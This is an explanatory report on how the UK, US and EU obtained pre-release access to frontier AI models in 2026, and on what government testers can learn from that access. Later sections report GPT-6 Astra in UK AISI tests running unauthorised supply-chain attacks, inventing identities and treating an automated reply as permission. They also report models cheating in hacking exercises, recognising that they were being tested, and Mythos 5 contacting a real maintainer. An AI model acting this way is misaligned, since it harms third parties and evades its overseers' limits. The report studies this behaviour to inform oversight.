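Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was coordinating with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. It did not explain why a long-standing tester could not use the model. Anthropic declined to comment to the *Financial Times*, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. Some British officials already suspected a request from Washington but had no confirmation at that point.

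Later in September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior American official said the US wanted to secure its own systems first. A British official then confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

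The request is the most likely reason for the omission, but nobody has shown this. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the request prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. Mint says only that the company appears to have followed it. It is also unclear why UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release that same week, when the American official called prior US testing "our policy with every new frontier model". The US may have already tested Astra, or OpenAI may have received the request too late.

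In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counted the September news as Anthropic's second refusal within a month to submit a model. The other accounts name only one such model, Mythos 5.1, so Kelly probably counted the same refusal twice.

Anthropic had good reason to take even an informal request seriously, because US export restrictions had forced it to take Mythos 5 offline only in June. An agreement with a foreign institute is of little use to a company if keeping it might provoke the company's own government. The British government seems to have anticipated this danger. According to Minval Politika, the *Financial Times* reported in August that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing access to the newest models.

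Even a brief US review can take up most of the time before a launch. Suppose a company plans to supply a model to its partners on 1 October, and the US takes the full 30 days, starting on 1 September. If UK AISI has to wait for the US review to finish, it gets the model on the same day as the partners. To give UK AISI 20 business days with the model before the launch, the company would have to give it to the US on about 4 August, eight weeks ahead. Few companies with close competitors will want to wait that long. Joint tests, like the one on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would avoid the delay.

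The US dropped its request by 11 October, after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. The Telegraph reported that the institute would again get unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Narayan said the next day that he was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest generation. Asked how long this would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

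The results on GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that access to OpenAI's models continued, but they do not show that Anthropic resumed its side of the arrangement. None of the reports of the reversal says whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1.

### The accord of 29 September

While the UK was still trying to restore its access, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on a voluntary safety pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* lists executives from SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Nvidia at the meeting. The accord thus also covered Meta and Nvidia, which were not among the five companies with known CAISI testing agreements.

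The accord calls for companies to have internal evaluations, external audits and board oversight, according to TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'*. These could make companies more careful, since an auditor could discover, for example, that a company had skipped its own safety tests. But the reported terms do not oblige companies to give any public authority an unreleased model. They also set no testing period before a launch and give officials no right to see a version without safeguards.

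The accord did not repair relations with the UK either, which regained access through separate talks. The June framework therefore remains the only known federal plan that deals directly with access before release.

The Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the accord. In the same article, Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asked what role government testing would play if companies were also encouraged to rely on internal teams and hired evaluators. A company under pressure could point to a private audit as a substitute for a government test. The two are not equivalent, because a company can end its contract with a private firm it dislikes, and private firms normally lack the classified information that makes a government test valuable.

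Trump's new Super Intelligence Force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, but this does not give officials access to unreleased models.

### What a government can do when a company declines

A government can wait until a model is generally released and buy access as an ordinary customer, with the commercial safeguards on. Governments outside the US could not do even this with Mythos 5.1, which was restricted to American organisations.

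De Zoete suggested another answer in his letter, arguing that the institute's relationships let it test a range of models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps". On this argument, if one company refuses, officials can test a rival's model to learn what the newest systems can do. This gives them a useful general warning but is a poor guide to a particular model. On Zero Energy, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If two models from the same developer can differ that much, a test of an OpenAI model cannot show that an Anthropic model is safe or how well Anthropic's safeguards hold.

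Testers can also study open-weight models without the developer's permission. UK AISI estimates that recent ones perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Testing open-weight models therefore gives officials a reasonable idea of what criminals will soon be able to run on their own computers, but it happens too late to help them prepare for the release of closed models with similar abilities.

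Political pressure worked best in the case of Mythos 5.1. The US reversed its position within about six weeks of the model's release, after lobbying by a minister and much press attention. This worked because the US government had caused the problem and could undo it. A company that refused for its own reasons might be harder to persuade, and a country with less influence in Washington could not expect the same treatment.

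A US agency has stronger means of persuasion, even without a testing law. The federal government buys AI products, can restrict exports and, under the June order, can help decide who gets a model early. A company may agree to testing because it fears the government will use one of these powers against it. Such pressure can secure access quickly, but it depends on the administration's priorities and gives the company no clear rules to follow.

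State law adds little. CMS notes that California requires large developers to assess and reduce catastrophic risks but does not expressly prohibit them from releasing a dangerous model, and that the maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

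## How the EU sought access to Mythos and OpenAI's models in 2026

For the first four months after Anthropic announced Mythos, the European Commission could only ask for access, because its enforcement powers did not take effect until 2 August 2026. Anthropic made the Commission an offer in late May, and by 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5. OpenAI was much faster with GPT-6 Astra, giving ENISA access within about a week of the launch.

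### Meetings without a model

On 7 April Anthropic supplied Mythos Preview only to the members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use the model to find and fix software flaws. Members may use it only for defence, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*. Anthropic backed the programme with up to $100 million in usage credits.

Most of the early members were American. Paul Timmers, a professor at KU Leuven and former Commission official, told Schaefer that European banks were among the most alarmed, because they rely on ageing software and a failure at one bank can spread to others. Large US banks already had the model, while European banks were losing time to repair their software. The Commission had to judge the danger from Anthropic's own descriptions and British test results.

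On 11 May the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it had held four or five meetings with the company. The Commission had been asking for access for weeks.

In early May, the European Parliament's internal market committee held a hearing on AI safety and cybersecurity, which Anthropic declined to attend, citing short notice. That month, 30 members of the Parliament from six political groups also wrote to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. They warned that the EU's cybersecurity rules were not ready for a new generation of AI hacking tools and called for ENISA to get access.

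The letter went to the Commission, which was already asking Anthropic for the model, but it may have helped Virkkunen's officials by showing the company that members from different parties shared the concern. Some members suspected that the obstacle was in Washington. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French liberal, told Schaefer that Europe could not claim strategic autonomy "if Washington decides which AI models we are allowed to see".

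Meanwhile, OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, to the Commission's AI Office and to European governments and businesses, along with security briefings by its engineers. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who runs the company's work with governments, said that "AI labs like ours shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety". Regnier welcomed the offer and said the talks with the two companies were "at different stages".

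Schaefer describes the model as already shared with EU authorities, but it is unclear whether any official tested it. In September, the Commission named the OpenAI models that ENISA had received, and GPT-5.5-Cyber was not among those reported.

### The offer from San Francisco

Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in the last week of May, at a meeting with the Commission in San Francisco. According to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos*, Regnier confirmed the offer on 1 June and warned that a new wave of powerful models was coming. Bloomberg's sources said that ENISA would join Project Glasswing.

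The two sides had not agreed on terms, although some headlines that day announced that ENISA had gained access. Bloomberg later reported that the offer "kicked off months of wrangling" over the type and scope of access.

Neither side has explained what they disagreed about, but Glasswing membership does not suit a public tester well, because the tester may need to have the model attack a simulated network rather than run it on the tester's own software. A rule that allows only defensive use could cover such a test, since its purpose is to protect others, but the tester would have good reason to ask for written confirmation.

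Info.sk reports that the access Anthropic would get to EU systems in return was also unresolved. No other account of the talks mentions this, so it deserves caution. Anthropic may have asked for far-reaching access, or Info.sk may have misdescribed an ordinary feature of the programme. For example, if ENISA used Mythos to check its own code, it would have to send that code to a model running on computers outside its control.

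### The US export restrictions

While the talks continued, Anthropic replaced the model with Mythos 5, which it released to a small number of Glasswing partners on 9 June. The same day, it released Fable 5, a more heavily safeguarded version, to the general public. US and British officials had tested Fable's safeguards in the preceding weeks. Anthropic's list of outside testers did not include an EU body.

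Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order applied inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign employees. US export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even if nothing leaves the country. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

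A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the order (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers. They had got past Fable 5's safeguards and persuaded the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited the flaw.

Anthropic considered this a poor reason to recall a product. It says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all eight of the other models it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit. The administration complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

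US officials also had an older worry about which foreign organisations had access to Mythos. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that they thought Anthropic had given the model to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. This worry mattered more for Europe because it affected every foreign applicant and was harder to resolve than the weakness in Fable's safeguards, which Anthropic fixed within weeks with a better classifier.

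The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions in two steps:

- On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions on an attached list, including government agencies. Their foreign employees could use it too. Everyone else still needed a licence, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".
- On 30 June, he ended the licence requirement for both models. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes his letter, which applied to all exports of the two models.

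Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic added a notice to its website that access to both models had been restored, but this was misleading for Mythos 5. According to the announcement below the notice, only a set of US organisations had regained access to that model, and Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government to expand access to other US and foreign partners. From 30 June, then, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply ENISA, but it still did not want to do so without the US government's agreement.

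It had good reason to be careful. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, told a congressional committee in July that the department had imposed the restrictions without consulting other agencies and had not needed to consult them (S&P Global, 2026). The department could therefore cut off a model again, on its own and within an afternoon. Lutnick also wrote in June that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these models.

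EU officials could use Fable 5 from July like any other customer, but this access was of little use for measuring the model's hacking skills. Anthropic set Fable's classifiers to block even many harmless security requests. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a tester who asked Fable to break into a practice network could easily end up measuring Opus instead.

### How much of the delay the restrictions explain

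From 1 June, when the Commission confirmed the offer, to 10 September, when it confirmed access, 101 days passed. The export restrictions were in force for 18 of them:

11 days before the order + 18 days under it + 72 days after it = 101 days.

Counting only the days they were in force, the restrictions account for 18 of the 101 days of waiting. But they also had an effect after they ended. Bloomberg writes that they complicated the negotiations and that foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained "in limbo" once the US had eased them. If Anthropic was waiting for the US government's consent all summer, US policy could account for as many as 90 days. If the obstacle was the argument with the Commission over the type and scope of access, US policy could account for fewer than 18, because the two sides might not have finished by the end of June even without the restrictions. Nobody outside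 the talks can say which figure is closer.

The wording of the order also left Anthropic free to give ENISA an older model in June. The order named Fable 5 and Mythos 5, while the model Anthropic was offering in late May was presumably Mythos Preview. But sharing it during a dispute about foreigners and Mythos would have been a provocation, and Anthropic may already have been moving its partners to the new version.

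Informal pressure from Washington might explain why the EU got nothing in April and May, before the June order could have had any effect. The White House opposed wider access to Mythos that spring, and Anthropic says that by 30 June it had been working closely with the US government for ten weeks, or since about 21 April. Anthropic may well have been able to make its offer in late May only because Washington had stopped objecting, but there is no public evidence of this.

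US supervision did not by itself keep an OpenAI model from the EU. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's first letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners that the US government had approved. According to Axios, the company had complained that the government's reviews were not sustainable. ENISA still received the cyber version of GPT-5.6 during the summer or in early September.

### What ENISA had by 10 September

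On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was "testing it now". *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reported that ENISA had also received GPT-5.6-Cyber and later GPT-6 Astra. ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released nine days earlier.

The Commission did not say on which day access to each model began. The intervals in the table run to 10 September, so they are upper limits.

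| Model | First release | ENISA's access | Time from first release | Access before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April, to partners | None known | – | No |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Unclear; GPT-5.6 itself on 26 June, to partners | Before GPT-6 Astra | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June, to partners | By 10 September | Up to 93 days | No |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, to partners | None by 10 September | – | No |
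| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September, to selected customers | By 10 September | Up to 7 days | Probably not before the limited release |

Anthropic announced its Mythos models when it released them to partners, so their times from announcement and from release are the same. For Astra, the seven days start from the launch announcement.

Press reports differ on how long the EU waited for access to Mythos. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) gives three months, counted from the release of Mythos 5 to selected partners. The Next Web gives five months (156 days), counted from the announcement of Mythos 5's predecessor in April. The longer figure is a fair measure of how long the EU waited for a model of this kind, but the three-month figure is better for comparing Anthropic with OpenAI because it covers a single model.

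The comparison still slightly favors OpenAI. ENISA got access to Astra within a week, but the date it received GPT-5.6-Cyber is unknown and could have been well after the model's release.

None of the known access clearly came before a release. Among the dated cases, only Astra is in doubt, because OpenAI offered the model to selected customers first and to others later. ENISA may therefore have had Astra before some of the public did. It could have received the model before 3 September, since the Commission gave no start date, but nobody has claimed this, and The Next Web describes the access as following the launch.

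When the Commission announced that it had secured access to Mythos, ENISA had access only to the version before Mythos 5.1. UK AISI did not have Mythos 5.1 either, so the EU was not singled out.

### Why OpenAI moved faster

The Commission has not said why the two companies behaved so differently, or whether EU pressure led to Anthropic's agreement. The usual explanations are commercial interest, security, US policy, the approaching enforcement of the AI Act and political pressure, but these fit some months much better than others.

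Commercial interest explains OpenAI's offer in May well, but it does not explain why Anthropic held back. OpenAI could present itself as cooperative while Anthropic looked evasive. It also offered the model to European businesses and governments, which are possible customers. But Anthropic sells to the same customers and had as much reason to keep the Commission happy.

Security is a better reason for Anthropic's caution in the spring. A leak of Mythos could have helped the criminals the programme was meant to stop. In UK AISI's tests, a newer version of Mythos did better than GPT-5.5, so OpenAI probably took a smaller risk when it offered a model based on GPT-5.5.

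This argument weakened over the year. Glasswing grew to about 200 organisations, including NATO, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. A specialised EU agency seems unlikely to be a greater risk than most of them, unless it wanted deeper access. In September, OpenAI also gave ENISA a model that OpenAI described as more capable than Anthropic's.

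US policy is the most convincing explanation for Anthropic's conduct over the summer. Anthropic said that it was coordinating with the government over foreign partners, and it limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations. OpenAI also answered to the US government and still supplied ENISA, but the government treated the two companies differently. The June order applied only to Anthropic, which had already clashed with the administration over military uses of its models. Schaefer reports that the government had left Anthropic out of a deal to supply AI tools for classified networks. Anthropic therefore had more to lose than OpenAI from sending a model abroad without permission.

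The AI Act's deadline may explain why both companies were willing to talk, because a company that volunteers before the Commission can compel it has more say over who tests its model and on what terms. The final arrangements are consistent with this. OpenAI offered its model to the AI Office in May, but the models that the Commission announced in September all went to ENISA, which does not enforce the Act.

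However, Anthropic and OpenAI faced the same deadline, so it does not explain the difference between them. Its arrival also did little to speed things up, since Anthropic gave access up to 39 days later. The Next Web calls the agreement one of the first clear examples of the system the Act was designed to create, but there is no sign that the Commission used its power to demand access.

Political pressure may have contributed to Anthropic's offer, which came within weeks of the hearing and the letter from the 30 members. Bloomberg writes that the offer followed "lobbying from the EU", but that lobbying included the Commission's own meetings, and it is impossible to tell whether the meetings or the political pressure had more effect. Public criticism did little to shorten the talks over the summer.

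US policy was probably the main cause of the delay in the handover after June. The delay in the first seven weeks looks more like ordinary caution by a company that did not yet trust the EU's testers, but this is less certain because little is known about what Washington told Anthropic in April and May.

### What the EU has not disclosed

The Next Web points out that neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA is testing. Anthropic describes the model as having fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but it may still have some, so ENISA's results may understate what the model can do. The same doubt applies to GPT-6 Astra.

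The terms are also private. Techzine reports that ENISA may use Mythos only for defensive purposes, but it does not report how long the access lasts, whether Anthropic can read the agency's prompts, or whether the agreement covers later versions. It matters a great deal whether ENISA may pass its results to the AI Office, because the AI Office could act on them. Anthropic told Glasswing members in May that they could share what they found with outsiders, including regulators. If ENISA has the same right, it can at least report software flaws to the AI Office, but it might not be allowed to share an assessment of the model itself.

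No findings from the tests are known either. ENISA's 2026 assessment of EU cybersecurity, which Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) summarised on 11 November, keeps the threat level at "substantial" but does not yet take AI into account. The assessment covers the two years to July 2026, before ENISA had Mythos 5, so it does not show whether the tests found anything alarming.

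The lost months may have left some companies exposed for longer. The same assessment reports that, in an ENISA survey, 45% of companies that manage IT services for others took more than three months to install critical security updates on critical systems. If ENISA had warned such a company about a flaw on 10 September, the company might still have been exposed in December. A warning in June, soon after Anthropic's offer, would have given it until September to install the update.

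ENISA has begun testing models that it can get without Washington's approval. ECO's *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral* (2026) reports that the agency is examining how well models from the French company Mistral find, repair and exploit flaws. *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models* (Chang, 2026) reports that the EU is also testing Chinese open-weight models. These models give ENISA practice and something to compare Mythos with, but they cannot replace the strongest American ones. The Commission also plans a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026.

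Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but it is not publicly known whether ENISA has access to either. In their open letter that month, The Future Society and other groups urged EU leaders to follow the Commission's information requests with formal evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market (Uuk summarises their demands).

The EU's digital ministers discussed AI safety around the start of December, shortly after Anthropic announced that Claude models not yet available to the public had solved some of the equations behind two new encryption standards. Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic* reports that Virkkunen took the announcement as a reason to strengthen Europe's cybersecurity. Hungary proposed placing independent evaluators inside the leading developers. The article does not mention whether anyone in the EU had been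 able to test the models.

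## What government testers can learn from the access they are given

ENISA has had access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra since September, but what it can learn from them depends on terms that nobody has published. Testers with poor access mostly err by missing something dangerous that the model can do, which Charnock and colleagues call a false negative. They can also overestimate a danger, for instance when they have no time to check a surprising result. How often they make either error depends on the version of the model, its safeguards, what the developer discloses about it, and the testers' computing budget, time, staff and freedom to publish.

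### The version and the computing budget

In an April test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview finished a simulated 32-step attack on a network called The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. The model started with access to the network and could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so testers learned little about its skill with industrial ones.

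Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can carry out an attack, but too few to estimate its success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%.

UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version the institute had tested by May finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The gain on The Last Ones could be luck, since two equally good versions would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The gain on Cooling Tower makes it much more likely that the newer version is really better.

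A test of an early version can therefore understate what the released model can do, even if the developer hides nothing. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change significantly during a test of 20 business days. Testers can avoid this by waiting for the final version, but then the developer has little time to fix any problems they find.

A small computing budget leads to the same error. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, officials would have concluded that Mythos Preview could not carry out the attack. The institute also estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take a human expert about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rises to about 14 hours.

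A single run with a larger token budget is affordable. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that a run of 50 million tokens on the institute's shorter tasks cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Testing becomes expensive when many tasks are repeated many times. Testers also have difficulty deciding when to stop raising the budget, because the success rate rises by about the same amount each time the budget doubles. Even 50 million tokens may no longer be enough. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy network used 73.1 million (Help Net Security), so a limit of 50 million would have turned at least half of its successes into failures.

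The April result gave governments a good reason to want Mythos Preview kept off general sale while owners of weak networks repaired them. But the testers had already given the model access to the network and did not penalize it for setting off alarms. So the result could not show how often a criminal using the model would break into a real company's network or avoid being caught.

Zero Energy closed part of this gap, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted weakness. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra still succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. But no security team was watching this network either, and one of Windows' built-in protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the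 result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

### Safeguards and information

When a model refuses a task, testers have to decide how to score the refusal. Martino Lena (2026) writes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that OpenAI counted refusals as successes in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra. This avoids missing a danger but may overstate what the model can do. Scoring refusals as failures may understate it and so miss a danger. Testers largely avoid the problem if the developer supplies a version that does not refuse.

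Testing a model's safeguards takes time. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported in December 2025 that UK AISI's specialists needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, up from minutes a few model generations earlier. Testers who gave up after an hour might now wrongly conclude that the safeguards hold.

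Developers can also tell testers how they built the model, which helps testers interpret a poor score. Testers who have not seen the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) may mistake an instruction to decline for a lack of skill. They also need to know what the developer removed from the training data to interpret gaps in the model's knowledge. In October, the AI Security Institute reported that such filtering works for open-weight models of proteins but that further training may undo its effects. If testers do not know about the filtering, they could mistake such a gap for a permanent limit.

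Outside testers who see a developer's own test results can notice what its staff overlooked, but companies sometimes share very little. OpenAI once told METR, a private evaluator, only that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal ones. That statement offered some reassurance about the tests METR ran, but it could not help METR find a danger that neither side had tested for.

### Time and staff

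In 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Its experts first thought attackers could not exploit them. After further analysis, they combined the flaws with another technique and got past the product's protections in about half their attempts, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). If the work had ended a little earlier, CAISI would have reported the flaws as harmless.

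CAISI made the discovery on the released product, but earlier access had helped its staff understand how the system worked. Charnock and colleagues write that testers who have one to three weeks can usually find only obvious weaknesses.

Extra time is of little use without people to interpret the results. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 records of test runs, many of them dozens of pages long. At ten minutes each, reading them all would take one person about half a year. Software can do much of the sorting, but someone still has to decide whether a model failed because the task was too hard or because a tool was broken.

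Testers also need to check how a model succeeded. In July, UK AISI reported that every model it tested sometimes cheated in its hacking exercises by doing something prohibited or outside the task to reach the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). A tester who looks only at the final score would credit a cheating model with a skill it may not have and miss its tendency to break rules.

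### The three access levels

The Code of Practice leaves open much of the detail about what access external evaluators should get. To make this more concrete, Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Prompts and answers, chain of thought, versions without refusals or classifiers | Fine-tuning on the testers' own data, probabilities of possible next words, classifier responses | Full view of the model's internal signals, freer fine-tuning, full access to classifiers |
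| Information | System prompt, outline of training topics, details of safeguards, brief statements on internal tests | Detailed test methods and settings | Full internal test reports, detailed breakdown of training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suitable for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Models whose release depends on the result |
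| Standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative methods |

The last row is the paper's interpretation. Under the Code, "appropriate" measures may follow best practice, the state of the art or more innovative processes, and the paper matches one level to each. It treats Level 1 as the minimum for signatories. It argues partly that signatories must already give some outside evaluators a model version with the fewest safeguards after release, and that doing so before release creates similar risks and costs. This is plausible, but the paper concedes that the Code is open to interpretation.

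Existing access does not match any single level. OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and CAISI details of their safeguards that belong in Level 2, but evaluators often get days rather than weeks, which is too short even for Level 1. According to the paper, as of January 2026 no company was known to have given external evaluators more than 20 business days, and no external evaluator had tried full white-box access on a closed model.

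According to the paper, companies could provide Level 2 today, but one kind of access cannot fully replace another. For example, more detailed outputs save time by letting testers reach a reliable estimate with fewer runs, while a complete description of the training data will not reveal a hidden behaviour that can be found only by inspecting the model's internal signals.

### GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks

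Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI tested whether the model would stay within its instructions. The testers gave it hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and an internet connection seemed to be available by accident. Other AI models simulated the tools and websites, so Astra could not reach anything real.

In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding reports that Astra attacked software projects unrelated to its task in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not say whether it could use the internet. When the instructions prohibited internet use, it did so in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%).

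On 28 September, UK AISI published a further evaluation of pre-release Astra with its cyber classifiers switched off. The evaluation covered supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that others rely on. Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval.

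OpenAI's own test, which it based on the Hugging Face incident, ranked the two models the other way round. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Astra may have become good at avoiding that particular mistake while remaining prone to others, and UK AISI warned that a full assessment must also look for failures that earlier models did not show. A government that had seen only OpenAI's figures would have had a much more favourable view of Astra.

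The British result gave officials grounds to ask for stronger monitoring and isolation before release, and showed that clear instructions help a great deal. It could not show how often customers would see such attacks, because the exercises were unusually difficult and OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block this behaviour. A rate of 29.2% does not by itself justify stopping a release, because that depends on how well the safeguards work, which this evaluation did not measure.

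### How a test can miss a rare danger

Suppose a model does something dangerous in 5% of runs. The chance that it behaves well in a single run is 95%, so the chance that testers see nothing in 20 runs is

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36, or 36%.

With 100 runs, the chance of missing the behaviour falls to about 0.6%. Testers need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. If each of the testers' runs took as long and cost as much, 59 runs would cost about $9,900, and testers would have to run nine copies of the model at once to finish within five days.

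Rarer behaviour is much harder to find. UK AISI observed a rate of 0.4% when it prohibited internet use. At that rate, testers would miss the behaviour about 67% of the time in 100 runs and about 13% of the time in 500. They would need almost 750 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Yet if customers ran the model 100,000 times a day in similar situations, the behaviour would occur about 400 times a day.

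This calculation assumes that each run has the same chance of showing the behaviour, whatever happened in the others. Real tests often break this assumption. Suppose the model always misbehaves in one of twenty kinds of task and never in the others. The average rate is still 5%, but a tester who picks one kind at random and repeats it 100 times has a 95% chance of seeing nothing. Varying the tasks would help this tester far more than adding runs of the same kind.

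### Models that recognise a test

The runs are also not independent if the model recognises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. Repeating the test then produces the same misleading result. UK AISI called this the main limitation of its September findings on Astra.

Apollo Research, which had access to Astra for three days, found signs in 41% to 51% of samples that the model recognized it was being tested, depending on how much reasoning it was allowed. Astra rarely misbehaved in these tests, but Apollo said this was not substantial evidence either way, according to Gooding. OpenAI also lists this awareness as a limitation of its own alignment tests.

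A model's awareness that it is being tested can distort the results in either direction. The model may behave better because it expects someone to check its work, or worse because it believes nobody can get hurt. If Astra attacked the simulated projects because it recognised the simulation, the British figures overstate the danger.

Still, an accident at UK AISI in July suggests that such attacks can also happen outside simulations. The institute had left the models connected to the live internet during hacking exercises, and they took unauthorised action there 19 times in 122 attempts, according to the technical report quoted by Willison. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 created an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and approached the person in charge of a real software project. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no resulting harm. It could not tell how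 far the model understood that it was dealing with real people. A model can also mistake a real system for a simulation, and attacking that system could still cause harm.

### Freedom to publish

A developer can act on a confidential report, but its customers and other governments cannot. If testers cannot publish, outsiders see only what the company chooses to emphasise. Gooding notes that OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra featured the company's favourable comparison with Sol but left out the independent findings that undercut it. Those findings appeared in the longer system card, the document on a model's tests and risks. UK AISI published further results 25 days after the launch, too late for the earliest customers but in time for many others.

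Publication also exposes weaknesses in the tests. UK AISI disclosed the setup error in Zero Energy and plans to correct it in the next version. Without that disclosure, readers would have slightly overestimated the significance of the two Astra models' perfect scores. Testers have good reasons to withhold some details, such as a working method for getting around safeguards, but they can still report the model's success rate, the number of runs and the state of its safeguards.

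### The capacity of the AI Office, ENISA and UK AISI

The EU's two bodies have far less testing experience than UK AISI, although the available staff figures are hard to compare.

| Body | Staff | Technical capacity |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | 36 people at the start of enforcement, according to The Next Web | Can appoint outside experts; has published no test of a frontier model |
| ENISA | "Not a large organisation", according to The Next Web | Tests models for cyber risks only; secure platform due by the end of 2026 |
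| UK AISI | More than 30 technical researchers in May 2024 | Teams for cyber, biological and chemical risks, loss of control and safeguards; its own simulated networks and software |

Financial Express, citing AP, reports that the EU added 38 people to the AI Office when enforcement began. They may be roughly the same team as the 36 people The Next Web reported, but if they are additional, the total would be 74. Agence Europe put the whole office's staff at 140. Either way, many of these people have to read company documents and prepare legal decisions rather than test models.

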